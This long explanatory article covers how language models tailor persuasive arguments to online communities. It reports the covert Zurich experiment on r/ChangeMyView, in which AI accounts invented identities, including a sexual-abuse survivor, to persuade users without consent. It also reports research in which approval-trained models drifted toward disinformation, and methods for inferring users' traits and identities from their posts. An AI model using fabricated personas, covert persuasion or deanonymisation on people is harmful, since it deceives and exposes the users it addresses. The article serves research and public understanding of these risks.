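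To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful argument with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that used similar vocabulary. Both arguments tried to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, often with similar claims, so differences in how they were written should stand out. The researchers then measured how much each argument's wording overlapped with the original post. If A is the set of different words in the argument and O the set in the post, one of their measures is

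*overlap = number of words in both A and O ÷ number of words in A*

They calculated this overlap separately for content words, such as "parking" or "customers", and function words, such as "the" and "but". Suppose somebody posts "Cycle lanes kill shops because drivers lose parking". The reply "Shops survive when drivers lose parking" has five content words, four of them from the post, so its overlap is 0.8. The reply "Shops rely on customers who arrive on foot" also has five but shares only "shops", so its overlap is 0.2.

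Tan and colleagues found that successful arguments overlapped less with the original post in content words. This was the most predictive feature they found, and a plausible reason is that new words often bring new information or a new way of looking at the question. Successful arguments also shared a larger proportion of their function words with the post, as if the writers had matched the poster's style while changing the substance. But when the researchers cut both arguments in each pair to the same length, the function-word result reversed, while the content-word result held.

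Successful arguments were also longer, calmer and more hedged, and contained more links. When the arguments were cut to equal length, links and calm wording were still associated with success but hedging was not, though cutting also removes much of the text. Moderators seemed to penalise both links and hedges in the group of forums that includes r/politics, so a reply that suits r/ChangeMyView could do badly there.

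These patterns only weakly predict which arguments succeed. A model that used only the overlap measures picked the successful argument from a new pair 65% of the time, compared with about 60% using length alone and 50% by guessing. Predicting which posters would change their minds at all was even harder. People who compared two posts did no better than chance at guessing which poster was more open to persuasion.

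These results are all correlations, and Tan and colleagues say they do not claim that any is causal. Challengers chose for themselves whether to include links or write long replies. Someone who knows a subject well may have both better reasons and more links, in which case adding links to a weak argument would achieve little. Early repliers may do better partly because a poster who has already conceded a point has less left to concede.

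Such a correlation can be misleading. The forum's frequent challengers had higher success rates than people who had tried less often, but practice may not be the reason. When Tan and colleagues followed individuals who had made at least 16 attempts, their success rates did not rise over time. Perhaps people who are good at persuading keep doing it, or perhaps challengers improve but move on to harder cases.

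### Style, rules and reasons

A persuader who wants to fit in with a community can try to sound like a member, obey its rules or offer what its members count as a good reason. Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A historian who has never visited r/AskHistorians could write an answer that its members value without sounding like a regular, and moderators could delete a regular's anecdote even if it matched the forum's style. In the Station Road example, the resident could write in the business group's style and follow its rules, but still fail because she offered collision records to people who wanted to know about takings.

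On r/ChangeMyView, writing differently from other members may even help persuade them. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the forum's top delta earners with equally active users who earned fewer. The top earners used more outside evidence and moral reasoning, and wrote less informally.

Posters there have also asked for arguments that might change their minds, and they have probably already considered the familiar ones. An argument from outside the community may therefore be more useful to them than one that members often repeat. This would fit both the low overlap in content words and the poor results of AI accounts that imitated the forum's style. The same argument could be useless in a community with another purpose. On r/creepyPMs, a support forum, moderators removed comments that argued with the original poster.

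## How can a language model fit an argument to a community?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, given the text so far. A persuader can make the model's writing suit a community by changing the text it starts from, changing the model itself, or keeping only the replies that seem to fit. There are five common ways to do this, and persuaders can combine them, as researchers did in the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView.

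| Method | Information it uses | What it can change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding context to the prompt | The forum's name, rules and recent posts, or the thread | Reasons, tone, length, which objection to answer | The model relies on a general impression of the group |
| Fine-tuning on the community's text | Thousands of past posts | Vocabulary, habits, typical opinions | The model copies bad habits or loses the purpose of the message |
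| Inferring a reader's traits | One person's past posts | Which reasons that person gets | Wrong guesses lead to mismatched messages |
| Choosing among several drafts | A second model's scores | Anything that varies between drafts | The second model's preferences differ from the community's |
| Learning from approval | Votes, clicks or purchases | The model's whole way of arguing | The model learns whatever wins, including falsehoods |

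### Describing the community in the prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to answer or continue. If the prompt describes a community, the model becomes more likely to use words that fit the description. A single sentence can be enough when the model's training data contains plenty about the group. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a one-sentence prompt that told a model to write as a pro-Russian military blogger, and a similar prompt for the Ukrainian side. Experts who reviewed the answers found them typical of each community.

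Those groups are much discussed and have sharply opposed views. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, set a harder test with 207 Reddit forums. They collected news articles about COVID-19 that forum members had discussed in 2020, had two of Google's Gemini models write a comment on each, and compared these with up to five of the most upvoted real comments. In some runs, the prompt contained only the article. In others, it also named the forum, or gave the forum's name and description and told the model to reason about the members' values before writing.

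When given the forum's name, the models were much better on average at reproducing the differences between communities, such as which forums were more negative, but hardly better at predicting how a forum would react to a particular article. Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments had the right attitude 59% of the time without the forum's name and 63% with it. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure fell from 63% to 62%, and to 60% with the description and the extra reasoning. The name improved predictions for some forums and worsened them for others.

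A persuader mostly needs the kind of prediction that improved least. The Station Road resident can't predict how a business group's members will react to losing 20 parking spaces just from knowing that the group is usually gloomy about the council.

Context from the thread may be more useful, because it contains what people have just said about the topic. Cima and colleagues tested this with counterspeech, or replies that challenge or calm a hostile post. Automating these replies could help, because people who write them often find the work distressing and may face retaliation. The researchers had Llama 2, a model from 2023, answer 128 toxic comments. They gave one version only the comment, another the comment and up to two earlier messages in the thread, and a third all of these plus ten of the commenter's past posts.

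Raters who saw only the toxic comment and the reply judged the version with both kinds of context more suitable than the generic one, and more likely to persuade the commenter to be civil. When other raters could see the context too, only the version with the thread alone was rated significantly more likely to persuade the commenter. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that heavy users of social media also expected the version with both kinds of context to do more to calm the wider conversation. All these ratings are bystanders' guesses, and the raters agreed little about which replies were better.

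### Training on a community's own text

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, to make it more likely to produce the words in a chosen set of examples. This can teach the model habits that would be tedious to describe in a prompt. For example, *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared human social media posts, which averaged about 140 characters, with posts by GPT-4o-mini. The unmodified model's posts averaged 230 characters and contained fewer misspellings than the human posts. After fine-tuning, the model's posts averaged 150 characters and contained about as many misspellings as the human ones.

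A model can pick up a community's opinions in the same way. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) identified committed Democrats and Republicans on Twitter and fine-tuned a separate model on each side's tweets. They used GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards. According to *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026), they then prompted each model about 16 public figures and 14 social groups, and averaged the attitudes in the tweets it wrote. They compared these averages with an April 2020 survey of 3,080 American adults. The models matched the survey much better than several simpler methods.

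Jiang and colleagues wanted to help the two parties understand each other. Someone could ask the models how the other side talks about an issue before discussing it with them. A campaigner could use the same models to rehearse a message. But matching a survey's average attitudes doesn't show that the models could predict how people would respond to an argument.

More recent work suggests that making text sound strongly like one community can make it less realistic. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues, 2026) collected over 16 million posts and comments from 112 forums related to life in cities, grouped the users in five different ways, and trained small add-ons to a language model for each grouping. Whichever grouping was used, the easier it was to tell which community a text imitated, the less the texts as a whole resembled real posts. Most members of a cycling forum write many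 comments that could have appeared anywhere, so a model that sounds like a cyclist in every sentence is unrealistic.

A model can also pick up bad habits from the conversations it is trained on. Nearly a fifth of the Reddit exchanges that Cima and colleagues used for training were toxic by their own measure. Adding these exchanges to a model's counterspeech training raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8% to 13.3%. Fine-tuned versions also stopped asking commenters to behave better, and the extra context was not the cause. Given the same comments, threads and posting histories, the unmodified model always attempted moderation, while a fine-tuned one failed to do so 91% of the time. Cima and colleagues concluded that putting context in the prompt is safer than training it into the model.

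Making a model sound more like a member of a community may generally make it harder to preserve the intended point. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) tested nine models on three social media platforms. The settings that made replies harder to distinguish from human ones also moved their meaning further from what the human had replied. Persona descriptions and fine-tuning did little to make replies more realistic and sometimes made them less so. Studies disagree on the separate question of whether fine-tuned text can escape detection.

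### Inferring traits from past posts

To tailor a message to one person, a persuader needs to know something about them, and people reveal more in their posts than they intend. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a post complaining about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", from which GPT-4 correctly deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make such turns.

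Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight traits per person. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%), and its accuracy for location was 86.2%. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and were 240 times faster.

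These figures measure agreement with the researchers' judgements, because the users never confirmed their details. The researchers could see which forums the comments came from and could search the web, and they counted only traits they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4 would probably have done worse on users who reveal less.

Removing obvious clues protects people only partly. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which deleted place names among other things. GPT-4 could still use regional slang and other indirect hints, and it identified the location about 55% of the time. Staab and colleagues suggest that language models could also help build better anonymisers that remove such hints before a person posts.

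Systems developed since 2023 build longer profiles. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, some of which the model had made up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched accounts belonging to the same person across Reddit's film communities. A persuader could use this method to combine what someone had revealed under several names.

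The newest models can sometimes recognise a writer without seeing their earlier posts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single recent Reddit comment, with no web access and no list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of the comments, and 69% when the writer had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Its success ranged from 79% on the programming forum r/cpp to 13% on r/AskAnthropology. These results suggest that some models learned a good deal about prolific posters during training, though recognising an account is different from inferring its owner's income or politics.

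Inferred traits are only useful if they are right. People joke, exaggerate and describe their relatives' lives, and a model may take all of it as fact about the writer. If it decides that a shopkeeper is a keen cyclist because he once posted about his daughter's bike, it may choose arguments that are unlikely to persuade him. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), which used classifiers much simpler than language models on Reddit comments, found that results also depend on the trait and the forum.

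### Choosing among several drafts

A persuader can have one model write several replies to the same post and a second model pick one. The second model can base its choice on a description of the community or on examples of what its members have liked. Some researchers train the second model specifically to predict persuasion.

The benefit depends on how well the judge's scores track what matters. If the drafts' persuasive effects follow a bell curve and the judge's scores are related to them in a straightforward way, then

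*average gain from choosing = r × s × m(n)*

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the real effects, and s is the standard deviation of those effects. The term m(n) is how far the best of n random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for sixteen. If s is 1 percentage point and r is 0.3, choosing from four drafts adds about 0.3 points, and choosing from sixteen adds about 0.5. Extra drafts don't help if r is zero, and they make the result worse if r is negative, because the judge has more chances to pick a bad reply.

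Models that know a community only from a description seem to be weak judges of what it likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell comments in the top 5% of scores from those in the bottom 70% in each of 15 Reddit forums. The measure is roughly the chance that a model ranks a popular comment above a less popular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result from prompting alone was 0.62, by GPT-4o when given the forum's description and the comment being answered. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored at most 0.57, and telling models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Much smaller language models trained on the forums' votes scored up to 0.71, and a trained classifier scored 0.74.

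With simple prompts, the larger models rejected over 80% of the comments that the forums had valued. They tended to miss inside references, casual humour and first-hand experience. A persuader that relied on such a judge would end up with polished, generic replies, further from the community's taste. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, and votes depend partly on timing, so no judge could have been perfect. Goyal and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Their own aim was to help communities, for example by finding good contributions that moderators could show to newcomers.

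Simpler automatic scores can be unrelated to human ratings, or even tend in the opposite direction. Cima and colleagues scored 36 versions of their counterspeech system on qualities such as relevance, readability and toxicity, then asked people to rate seven of them. The automatic ranking had a correlation of −0.05 with the ranking by people who saw only the comment and reply, and −0.43 with the ranking by people who also saw the context. The two human rankings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other.

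The automatic scoring method helps to explain this. A reply counted as relevant if it shared words with the toxic comment, and as adapted if it differed from what the generic model had written, so a short, irrelevant or rude reply could count as adapted. One of the highest-scoring versions was the fine-tuned one that had stopped moderating in 91% of its replies. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only seven versions to compare, but a persuader who relied on the scores would have chosen a poor version.

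### Learning from approval

A persuader can also train a model on the audience's reactions. The model writes several messages, the audience chooses between them, and further training makes messages like the winners more likely. The persuader does not have to understand the community, because its members' choices show which messages they like.

Selecting drafts by approval can reward things the persuader did not intend, such as invented details. Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and that such a draft beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winners will then have one. If the model learns to match the winners and the process repeats, the share reaches about 11% after ten rounds.

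El and Zou (2025) observed this kind of drift in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different readers, who explained their reactions and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown below, also trained it to predict the readers' explanations. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

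| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across the two models, nine of the ten measures got worse, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In another case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

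The headline figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts and amounts to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular with the simulated readers, but they contained less disinformation. So training on approval does not always make a model less truthful, but it does when the audience prefers the false version and cannot check it.

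Simulated readers may have different tastes from real ones. El and Zou tested this with real people only for Llama's sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. Forum members who know the subject might punish an invented number that simulated readers liked. But the incentive could also be stronger in a real forum, where an account can keep learning from votes for months.

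### Why do models caricature groups?

Much of a model's training text about a group comes from people outside it. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises two resulting problems that Wang and colleagues identified. A model that plays a member of a group often reflects outsiders' views of the group instead of what members say about themselves. It also makes members too similar to one another.

*Shachi* (2025) describes a way to measure caricature that Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed. One score measures whether a simulated person differs from the model's default, and another measures how much the model exaggerates the features associated with that kind of person. A good imitation would differ from the default without exaggerating those features.

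The problem affects some groups more than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models write self-descriptions for people of different backgrounds. The descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic people varied less and contained more words that marked the person's group. The models wrote up to 10.5% of the Hispanic descriptions in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group.

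Adding detail to a description of a person does not reliably help a model simulate them. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that richer descriptions often made simulated people less varied. Descriptions that gave only age and gender predicted behaviour better than detailed customer profiles. Models can also reject combinations of traits that seem unlikely but do occur in real people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) mentions a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

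Recent frontier models have similar trouble. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) gave Gemini, GPT and Claude models descriptions of real people who had taken part in studies of reading and subtitles. The models relied on the stated facts, a stereotype or their own default, and mostly missed the differences between groups. Preferences about how subtitles are split are very different from political views, so this is only indirect evidence about arguments.

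Part of the cause may be the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used models without this training because they keep more of the disagreement, discomfort and prejudice that people express.

A persuader that caricatures a community will write arguments that suit few of its members. A model might assume that everyone in the Station Road business group drives, resents cyclists and cares only about takings, when some of them cycle to work and several may be more worried about deliveries than customers.

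### The assistant's own voice

A model may keep its usual style even when it has the right information about a community. Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to score replies in their simulated r/ChangeMyView debates for social signals such as trust, knowledge (offering information) and similarity (pointing to shared interests or views). Human comments that earned a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that did not, and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity. The models expressed trust, but they had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than the successful human comments, and 39% lower odds of conveying similarity.

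GPT-3.5, one of the three models, was even more likely than the successful humans to reply to information with information, and to appeals to common ground with similar appeals. All three models date from 2023, and the prompt contained only the post and an instruction to change the writer's view. The experiment therefore shows how those models argued by default, not how well they could have adapted to the forum.

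Current models have different habits, but they are still recognisable. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to identify the source. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The explanations described GPT models as hedging their claims and often using aphorisms, Claude models as granting the other side's points before answering them, and Gemini models as often using intensifiers and clichés. Desai and colleagues did not ask the models to disguise their style, so a forum reply written to fit in might be harder to identify.

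More capable models do not always have a wider range of styles. In tests of simulated users, *Back in Style* (2026) found that more detailed style instructions helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more than the stronger Claude Opus 5. Personas with conspicuous habits, such as an anxious user, were the easiest to tell apart. With every model, personas defined mainly by what they leave out, such as a busy person who writes plainly, could be told apart no better than by chance. This matters in forums, where fitting in often means leaving out things such as the polite opening, the balanced summary and the closing offer of help.

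### Small communities and other languages

Every method here works best with communities that have produced a lot of text. Jiang and colleagues say their approach needs a large enough sample of a group's posts or of the media it follows. *Geospatial AI* proposes training similar models for individual states or congressional districts, where the samples would be smaller. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 never identified an account that had not previously posted in the forum.

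Most of the evidence also comes from English-language Reddit. Wen and colleagues, for example, kept only English text and chose forums that had regularly discussed COVID-19. A model that can imitate r/politics may not be able to imitate a Welsh-language parents' group, and little research has measured how large the difference would be.

A member of a small community can make up for some of this by supplying the context herself. The Station Road history group may have a few hundred posts that no model has seen. If the resident pastes in some recent threads, a model can pick up the group's tone and usual topics. She may also know that the group's founder fought the last set of bollards and that members trust one retired surveyor on kerbs, but she will have to tell the model this unless somebody has written it down.

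## What happened when AI accounts argued in a real Reddit community?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich deceived people on r/ChangeMyView by using AI accounts to argue with them without their knowledge or consent. The researchers compared generic replies, replies tailored to the poster, and replies in the style of comments that had already earned deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view. The replies in the forum's own style did worst, but flaws in the experiment make it hard to say why.

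The team never published a full paper. Its results come from an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*, which it wrote while the experiment was still running.

### How the accounts wrote their replies

A language model first screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because some of the models had no training data from after that year. The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions for topic and reading difficulty.

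| Condition | What the model was given | Which model wrote the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Personalized | The post, and the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | The same mix |
| Community-aligned | The post | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas |

For the personalized replies, another model guessed the poster's traits from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which listed options such as age brackets and allowed the answer "unknown". The instructions also included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

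In every condition, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a judge model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posted them after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

The team started with 34 accounts, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Within two weeks, 21 had been shadow-banned, meaning they could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. The remaining 13 accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averages 7,000 a day.

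### How often did the replies earn deltas?

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team discarded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478. The table gives the percentage of replies that earned a delta, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fits the data reasonably well). The last column compares each rate with those of individual experts, meaning people who had already earned at least 30 deltas and had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment.

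| Replies | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Experts with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 98% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 96% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 75% |
| All human direct replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

Tailoring replies to the poster's likely traits made little visible difference. Personalized and generic replies differed by about two deltas (awards for changing someone's view), and the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point loss to a 10-point gain. Much larger laboratory experiments give a better idea of what personalization adds.

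The accounts also collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so members seem to have accepted their comments. The team did not break this figure down by condition, so the community-aligned replies may have been more welcome than the others even though they persuaded fewer posters.

### Did the forum's own style make the replies less persuasive?

One possibility is that the community-aligned replies were just unlucky. The team did not report how many posts each condition had, but an even split would give about 159, and groups of that size would produce the published intervals. On that assumption, the uncertainty in the gap between generic and community-aligned replies is

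*standard error = √(0.168 × 0.832 ÷ 159 + 0.090 × 0.910 ÷ 159) ≈ 0.037*

The gap is 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 15 points. This is thin evidence, because the gap corresponds to roughly 27 deltas against 14, and the interval would have included zero if the community-aligned replies had earned two more.

Combining the generic and personalized replies gives a steadier comparison, and it seems fair because the same models wrote both kinds and both did about equally well. Together, the replies earned deltas 17.4% of the time. That makes the gap 8.4 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 14.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

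A more serious problem is that the community-aligned replies differed from the others in two ways. They imitated the forum, and they came from a single model, while the other replies came from three. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4o at this kind of argument, the judge could have picked Claude's drafts in the other two conditions but not in the community-aligned one, and the community-aligned replies would have lost whatever their style. Three models also probably produce a wider range of drafts than one, which gives the judge more to choose from.

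Fine-tuning could also have done harm, as it did when Cima and colleagues trained a model on Reddit conversations. A comment may have earned a delta because it was posted early or because its writer knew something about the subject. A model trained on such comments can learn their style without learning what made them succeed.

A fourth condition, with all 16 drafts from an ordinary GPT-4o, would have shown how much of the gap was due to the choice of model. Outsiders can't work this out from the comments that the forum's moderators later released, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*, because the release does not record which model or condition produced each comment. So the experiment is fair evidence that this system for imitating r/ChangeMyView did worse than a generic reply, but much weaker evidence that the forum's style was the reason.

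### What happened to the missing posts?

The team dropped 55% of the posts it had replied to. Random assignment can't keep the groups alike if posts then disappear for reasons related to the outcome, which is quite likely on r/ChangeMyView. Posters must engage with people who challenge them, so moderators may remove posts by people who would never have awarded a delta, which would raise the delta rates among the remaining posts. Posters who clearly lost the argument may also delete their posts, which would lower those rates.

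The comparison between conditions would still be fair if posts disappeared equally often and for the same reasons in all three, but the team did not report deletions by condition.

Other published totals are larger than those in the abstract.

| Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|
| The extended abstract | 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained; the rates imply about 70 deltas |
| The moderators, as Ho reports | About 1,700 comments |
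| The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* | 1,783 comments and 137 deltas |
| The released comments, as Jaidka and Ahmed count them | 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, from 33 accounts |

These figures can be roughly reconciled because they count different things. At 10 to 15 comments a day, the accounts would have posted between 1,200 and 1,800 in four months. The release covers 33 accounts, so it must include most of the shadow-banned ones, whose comments nobody could see. It also includes comments from four other forums. The abstract leaves out the deleted posts and possibly the experiment's last comments. Follow-up replies explain little of the difference, since the release has only 17 more comments than threads.

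Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives a success rate of 7.7%, less than half the rate the abstract reports for generic replies. Part of that drop comes from counting comments that nobody saw. The success rate across all 1,061 posts is a better check. If the dropped posts produced no deltas, that rate was about 70 ÷ 1,061, or 7%. If all 137 deltas came from the 1,061 posts, it was 13%. The average among the 478 posts that the team kept was nearly 15%. Deletions could therefore have inflated the headline rates considerably, though even 7% is more than twice the human baseline.

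### Were the accounts better than human debaters?

The 2.7% baseline is low in some respects because it includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even people who only asked a question. It also includes posts the AI accounts would have skipped, unless the team applied the same filter to human and AI replies. In another respect, the baseline is generous to the human commenters, because a reply counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the conversation beneath it. Early replies tend to do better on this forum, but the team says its results held after it accounted for timing.

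The comparison with experts is more informative, and the result is still impressive, but the models had an advantage that honest debaters lack. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes a prompt that the team had planned to use. It banned lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. In a discussion of immigration, one account invented a Hispanic wife and used her relatives as evidence, claiming that nearly all of them had immigrated legally and favoured strict controls.

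Willison argues that the experiment may have shown only that commenters with an invented life story, whether or not an AI invents it, are more persuasive than those who have to stick to their own. The results don't rule this out. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the released comments claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. They used a language model to label the comments and checked 100 of its identity labels themselves.

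At least some of the generic or community-aligned replies probably used invented identities, although The Decoder suggests these were part of the personalized condition. Invented identities appeared in 43% of the comments, which is more than one condition could account for if each produced about a third. It is unknown whether the fine-tuned model invented fewer or less convincing identities than the others. If it did, that would be another explanation for its lower score.

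*Change My View?* (2026) points out that deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts of opinion. They can also exaggerate how much someone's view has changed. In one example the Zurich team used, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects, and somebody replied that this would cause resentment between colleagues. The poster gave a delta for factors they had previously ignored, but did not withdraw the proposal. The Zurich researchers did not follow up with the people they had persuaded, so there is no way to know how many would have kept their new view after learning that the family or trauma that helped persuade them was made up.

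*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since provided much stronger evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems beat professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the humans had researched their issues and could win £1,000. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The claim that AI can out-argue skilled people therefore no longer depends on the Zurich experiment, but a model has less room to benefit from supplying more information faster in a single forum reply.

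### Did anybody notice?

According to the extended abstract, users of r/ChangeMyView never raised concerns that AI might have written the accounts' comments. The team took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The observation covers only what people said. Some users may have had doubts without voicing them, and the forum's rule against accusations of bad faith may have discouraged users from calling each other bots. The experiment produced no detection rate because nobody asked the posters at the time whether they thought they were talking to a person.

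Reddit's own systems were better than its users at detecting the AI accounts. According to a copy of 404 Media's first report, hosted on the site Administrata, automated spam filters issued the 21 shadow bans. The filters missed the other 13 accounts, and they may have reacted to how the new accounts behaved rather than to their writing.

Across all the AI comments, Jaidka and Ahmed found that about 75% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. They say both figures are far above those for human comments in earlier research, but note that nobody has yet compared the AI comments with human ones from the same threads. The 93% figure is also less informative because r/ChangeMyView requires direct replies to challenge the post.

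### Consent and false identities

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, in an announcement listing accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments, including one in which an account claimed to have been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman and used the story to make a point about how society treats male victims.

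Human reviewers had supposedly checked all of these comments for harmful content and approved them. They apparently did not consider a false account of sexual abuse harmful in itself, even when it was addressed to someone who wanted to discuss the subject seriously.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had sought it. They also objected that the team had switched from values-based to personalized arguments without a new ethics review. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* repeats that objection and adds that the study had no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Bots and trolls matter for the overall success rates but less for the comparison between conditions, since random assignment should have spread them evenly.

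The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued mainly that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study that asked for consent could not show what a malicious operator might achieve. They added that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, that the number of comments was negligible, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the work.

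The first argument has some merit, because a poster who expects an AI reply will read it differently. That explains why the team did not tell the posters, but not why it did not tell the moderators, who say they had helped more than a dozen research teams. The team also did not need to invent abuse survivors to compare three kinds of tailoring. Banning false identities would have made the experiment less harmful and its results easier to interpret.

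The ethics committee's approval was also more qualified than the defence suggests. The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

Outside experts were mostly harsh about the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared for the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that informed consent is fundamental to respecting participants.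 *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, also calls the experiment unethical.

The university at first defended the research. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. Then Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ..." and announced formal legal demands. Within days the university said it would investigate and that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

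Reddit banned the accounts. It also refined its automated detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. No outcome of the legal demands or the university's inquiry seems to be public.

### What have researchers tried since?

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on a live forum, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so in the same way. Researchers have other options. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions, which the moderators considered acceptable. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) studied the insider language of Reddit communities and used accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots to post there. The comments themselves carried no label, so the paper acknowledges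 that some members may not have realised they came from bots.

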